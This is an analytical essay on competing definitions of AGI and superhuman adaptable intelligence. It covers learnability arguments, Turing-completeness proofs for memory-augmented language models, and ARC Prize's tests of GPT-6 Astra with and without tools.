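Whether an AI learns as efficiently as a human depends on whether one counts actions, money or energy. GPT-6 Astra, the version that ARC Prize studied in detail, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so by that measure it learns the games more efficiently than a typical person. But one run through the test cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity equivalent of the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

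ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. The games are much simpler than learning to run a restaurant, because they are small, they have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

### Three criteria and seven failures

Besides separating learning from doing, Goldfeder and colleagues have a second axis for the tasks that count, with four options: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They then propose three criteria for a good target:

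- It must be feasible, at least in theory.
- It must be consistent, so a definition that claims to be general must really be general.
- It must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

They find that each of the definitions they examine fails at least one:

| Definition, in brief | Credited to | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Match an educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | Inconsistent, because human thought isn't general |
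| Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Morris and colleagues | Inconsistent, because it covers only some tasks |
| Do nearly any mental task humans can | Hassabis | Inconsistent, because it leaves out non-human and physical tasks |
| Acquire skills efficiently | Chollet | Inconsistent, because it is "general" only in a limited sense |
| Combine a wide range of tasks with human-level performance | Morris and colleagues | Not feasible with finite resources |
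| Achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Legg and Hutter | Not feasible with finite resources |
| Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Not assessable, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

The second and last rows contain the same sentence from OpenAI's charter, but with different sources and verdicts. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind quoted it as one of nine existing definitions, and objected that some tasks that need intelligence have no clear economic value. Their own proposal rates systems separately on how well they perform and how many tasks they cover, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls depth and breadth. So the fifth row is roughly their view, and the second row is a mistake.

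The four verdicts of inconsistency are mostly objections to the word "general". If Hendrycks and colleagues renamed their target "educated-adult AI", they could keep every test and the inconsistency would disappear. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that a misleading name can lead a field to choose too narrow a goal. That may be true, but then they are objecting to the narrowness of the goal, whatever its name.

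Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence too quickly. Nobody can build an agent that does well in every computable environment, but an agent can still improve its score on the measure. Their better objection is that nobody can calculate that score.

### SAI by the same criteria

SAI easily passes the consistency test because it isn't presented as general. It is still defined by reference to people, since an AI with SAI must be able to learn to exceed them at everything they can do. This is in some tension with Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint that human benchmarks limit the field, although SAI does set the target above human level.

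Goldfeder and colleagues define the target in two ways. The paper's abstract requires the AI to exceed people at anything *important* that they can do, whereas the formal definition covers *any* task they can do. Under the formal definition, an AI that could learn medicine, plumbing and physics but not yodelling would fall short. For tasks outside the human range, the formal definition requires "utility", which they say they have not yet precisely defined. They consider the exact choice largely irrelevant to their argument, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the target, because it determines which tasks the AI has to learn.

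Goldfeder and colleagues propose to measure SAI by how quickly an agent acquires new skills. But the assessor still has to choose which skills to test, and the things an AI might learn are as endless as the things it might do. If a sample of tasks is good enough to measure learning, a sample should be good enough to measure performance too. Speed also depends on what the agent already knows. A program with chess built in would "learn" chess instantly, which is why Chollet's definition accounts for prior knowledge and experience. Goldfeder and colleagues call their definition most similar to Chollet's, but their metric doesn't account for either.

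They argue that an agent with finite energy can't do an infinite number of tasks well, because each task would get almost none of the energy. An adaptable agent avoids part of this problem by learning only the tasks it needs. But the No Free Lunch theorem implies that no learning method suits every kind of problem, so limited resources also restrict what an agent can learn. SAI is therefore feasible only if "utility" excludes enough tasks.

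Goldfeder and colleagues say that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry, but their definition describes one intelligence that can learn both. These positions are compatible if one learner produces many specialists, as a medical school trains similar students to become surgeons and psychiatrists. The specialists would not need the learner's broad ability.

They also expect specialists to outperform generalists, since tasks can compete for space in the same network. They cite AlphaFold, which became very good at predicting protein shapes because its designers concentrated on that one task. But learning one task can also help with another when the two have something in common. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a single model scored 98% on the hardest level of a mathematics test called FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a test of exploiting security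 flaws. A specialist with the same resources might still beat it at any one of these, but breadth has evidently hurt its performance less than the slogan suggests.

### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that human-like AI isn't feasible at all, at least if engineers try to produce it by machine learning. Their argument grants the engineers perfect equipment and as many examples of human behaviour as they want:

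1. The engineers need a program below a certain length that responds as a person might, noticeably more often than random guessing would.
2. Suppose they had an efficient method that always found such a program whenever one existed.
3. They could then use it to distinguish data that some short program fits perfectly from data that no short program fits better than chance.
4. Anyone who could always do this efficiently could also efficiently solve problems like finding the largest group of guests with no feuds.
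5. Most computer scientists think nobody can do that.
6. So the engineers have no such method.

The theorem is about a method that works for every possible set of examples. Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replied that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data, because human behaviour is not an arbitrary set of examples. It may have structure that makes it much easier to learn, and learning systems may have built-in preferences that suit this structure. The proof also doesn't depend on the behaviour being human, so the same reasoning would apply to recognising cats, which networks learn to do very well.

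Van Rooij's own earlier work suggests a similar reply. The host's problem is manageable even with 80 possible guests if only five are troublemakers, and learning from human behaviour may also have some feature that stays small enough to make it manageable. Nobody has identified that feature, and van Rooij and colleagues could fairly ask what it is, but not knowing why learning works doesn't prove that it can't.

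The argument also has little bearing on SAI. Programs have surpassed people at chess by playing against themselves, without copying human games, so an AI may exceed people at a task without learning to behave like them.

### General without being universal

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI already exists. As Johnson reports for the university, they start by rejecting several requirements for general intelligence. They say it needn't be perfect, because experts make mistakes, or universal, because nobody can do every mental task, and people can't control eight arms independently as an octopus can. They also say it needn't resemble or exceed human thought.

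They then look at increasingly demanding evidence, much as one would with a person. The first level includes basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes medals at international olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the third includes revolutionary discoveries. They found that the best language models had reached the first two levels, and that few people ever reach the third. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". (LLMs are large language models.)

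Chen and colleagues start from nearly the same fact as Goldfeder and colleagues, that people can do many things but not everything. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that people aren't general, while Chen and colleagues infer that being general doesn't require doing everything. The second inference fits the ordinary meaning of "general" better, and it doesn't require treating human abilities as the limit for machines.

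It is harder to say whether the models of early 2026 passed. Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 only 57% a few months before, largely because they required continual learning and several visual skills. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* suggests caution about treating either failures or successes as evidence. If the strengths of AI are arranged very differently from ours, a system could fail at something obvious and still be generally intelligent, or do excellently on an IQ test without having broad abilities.

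Yampolskiy's definition is much stricter, so he concludes that true AGI would already be superintelligent. No person could compete with a machine that can learn whatever people, bats and the best specialised programs can, so an AGI would never be only as capable as a person.

No program can meet this definition if it is read strictly, but a weaker version of the conclusion still holds. Computers already calculate and read much faster than people. Suppose an AI does both, and the only human ability it still lacks is remembering last week's conversation. Once its engineers fix this, it will at least match people at everything and far exceed them at some things. "Human-level" would then describe only its weakest abilities. The AI might still not be superintelligent as Hendrycks and colleagues define the term, because their definition requires greatly exceeding people in virtually every area.

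### A language model as Turing's clerk

Turing's clerk needs only a few rules and a limited memory, provided there is plenty of paper. Engineers can use the same design by giving a language model external memory to write to.

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the window is fixed and the model uses no randomness, it can receive only finitely many different texts and always gives the same response to each. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that such a model is therefore a finite automaton.

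Schuurmans connected a Google model called Flan-U-PaLM to an external memory and made it imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each step works as follows:

1. A simple program fetches the instruction for the current state and inserts the symbol from the current square.
2. The language model reads this and writes out the new symbol, the direction to move and the next state.
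3. The simple program stores the result, and the cycle begins again.

Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state has the same instruction for both symbols, so only 29 cases need checking. The model got all 29 right. Because it always gives the same answer to the same prompt, those 29 answers guarantee that every step of every computation is correct. Schuurmans also kept the simple program too weak to do the computation by itself.

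The proof assumes unlimited external memory, just as the clerk needs unlimited paper. Finding a form of instruction that worked also took some effort, and some other models failed. Flan-U-PaLM, though universal in theory with that memory, couldn't reliably follow an instruction of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

A model can also use its own output as external memory. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, does only a fixed number of rounds of processing if it answers immediately, but it can do more by writing intermediate steps first. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2024) proved that a transformer that can write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Their proof assumes that the transformer can look back at everything it has written, and that the precision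 of its numbers increases slowly with the length of the text. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

### What the proofs assume

Assumptions like these are a problem for claims about real models, whose window and precision are fixed. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that such proofs describe a family of larger and larger models, one for each length of input, and so don't show that any single model is universal. What a single model can compute depends heavily on what happens to text that no longer fits in its window:

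| Method | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replace older text with a short summary | No more than a finite automaton |
| Read from the front of the text, remove one symbol there and add one at the end | As much as a Turing machine whose tape is about as long as its input |
| The same, but sometimes add two symbols | Anything computable |
| Read and write an external memory | Anything computable |

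A summary of fixed length can take only finitely many forms, so however good the summaries are, the system can't check the addition of two numbers when there is no limit on their length. In the second method, the text never gets longer, because the system removes a symbol for each one it adds. If the system could add two symbols for each one it removes, the text could grow without limit and serve as unlimited memory.

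*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a proof that transformers are Turing-complete and infers that nothing fundamental prevents them from tracking a changing situation. According to Cui and colleagues' analysis, this is true only if the whole system handles its memory suitably.

Newer proofs remove some of the assumptions. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) lists results from 2025 and 2026 for transformers whose numbers have constant precision, and for transformers with softmax attention, the usual method of weighting earlier words. According to Cui and colleagues' survey, the constant-precision proofs still require a context window that grows with the memory the task needs, and the softmax proofs still assume unlimited precision.

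In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans and colleagues also removed the need for a separate memory by using the growing text as the tape. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026), Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans reduced the number of rules the model must follow to 1,857 and found an instruction that made Meta's Llama 4 follow every one correctly.

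They did the same with untrained networks with random weights, by training a codebook to translate the symbols into inputs that produced the right outputs. This resembles niplav's tulip, in which the gardener does most of the computing, but the codebook does less than the gardener because it translates each symbol separately and the network still has to combine them. If a random network can be universal, universality can't be what makes a trained model intelligent. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes models easier to program. A trained model resembles the clerk, who can start work on a stranger's instructions within minutes.

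Hassabis's statement that brains and AI models are both approximate Turing machines therefore fits models well, as long as they have enough memory. But it doesn't give engineers much of a target, because a model can meet it without any training.

### Should tools count?

Memory makes a large practical difference even on tasks that don't require universality. ARC Prize tested Astra with two arrangements. In the standard one, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and scored at most 62.7%. In the other, it also kept its earlier reasoning between turns and summarised long conversations, and scored up to 99.9%. On the games that both arrangements solved, the second was more than three times as fast. Summaries are the weakest method in Cui and colleagues' table, but their limit matters only for tasks that need unlimited memory, unlike these games.

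A gap of 37 percentage points raises the question of what the test measures. Hendrycks and colleagues would count some of this help as a "capability contortion", meaning one ability used to hide the lack of another. Their examples are using very long context windows to make up for models that can't form lasting memories, and letting models search documents to make up for unreliable recall. They therefore disable external tools in their tests of arithmetic, written working memory, long-term storage and factual recall.

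Ordinary memory tests don't allow people to take notes either, so the rule is fair for finding out what a brain or a model can do alone. But it is a strange rule for deciding whether a system is as capable as an educated adult, because educated adults use notes all the time. One of Hendrycks and colleagues' sample questions is 15,267 divided by 721, which most adults would want to work out on paper. A model that writes out its working is already doing something similar, even with its tools disabled. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people often need tools to draw a complicated picture, but they still count the ability to draw.

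Clark and Chalmers would probably see a model's stored notes much as they see Otto's notebook, provided the model consults them reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues' more convincing objection is the practical one that long context windows take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and don't work well for tasks that take weeks. Searching a database of facts is also not the same as learning from experience. They suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it learns. But if a future system could use its files to remember a cipher for months and apply it correctly, it would be hard to say what practical ability it lacked.

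The sensible solution is to report results both with and without tools, as ARC Prize now does. Its comparison with people still isn't quite even, because Astra could keep notes while the human players had no scratch pad.

### Agents that make their own tools

Almost nobody uses the best models on their own. An AI agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and keeps track of what has happened so far. OpenAI says Astra can operate computers, browse the web, write software and do other professional work.

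Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that language models can manage long tasks, because the models' errors build up. Their calculation is the same as the one for the careless clerk, and it assumes that nobody corrects the errors. The clerk's colleagues solved the problem by checking each step, and agents can do something similar.

Two entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* rely on such checks. One, Retrodict, records every frame of a game, and any rule it proposes must explain all the frames so far before it can make another move. The other, Tycho, can have a second program build a working model of the game and test it by trying to prove it wrong. In July 2026, before GPT-6 came out, Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games for about $3,000. ARC Prize's main results use different games.

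In a further experiment, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. A fourth compared Astra's predictions with what happened. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, since the human players had no code interpreter. But Astra wrote the maze programs itself during the game, so they are better evidence of its own ability than a ready-made maze solver would have been.

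Astra also invented notation. Its notes on one game include the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in the order Astra has to make them. Rumelhart and colleagues thought in 1986 that inventing a notation takes real insight into the problem, while following one takes little more than recognising patterns. Astra's shorthand is much simpler than place value, but Astra devised it for a game that came without instructions.
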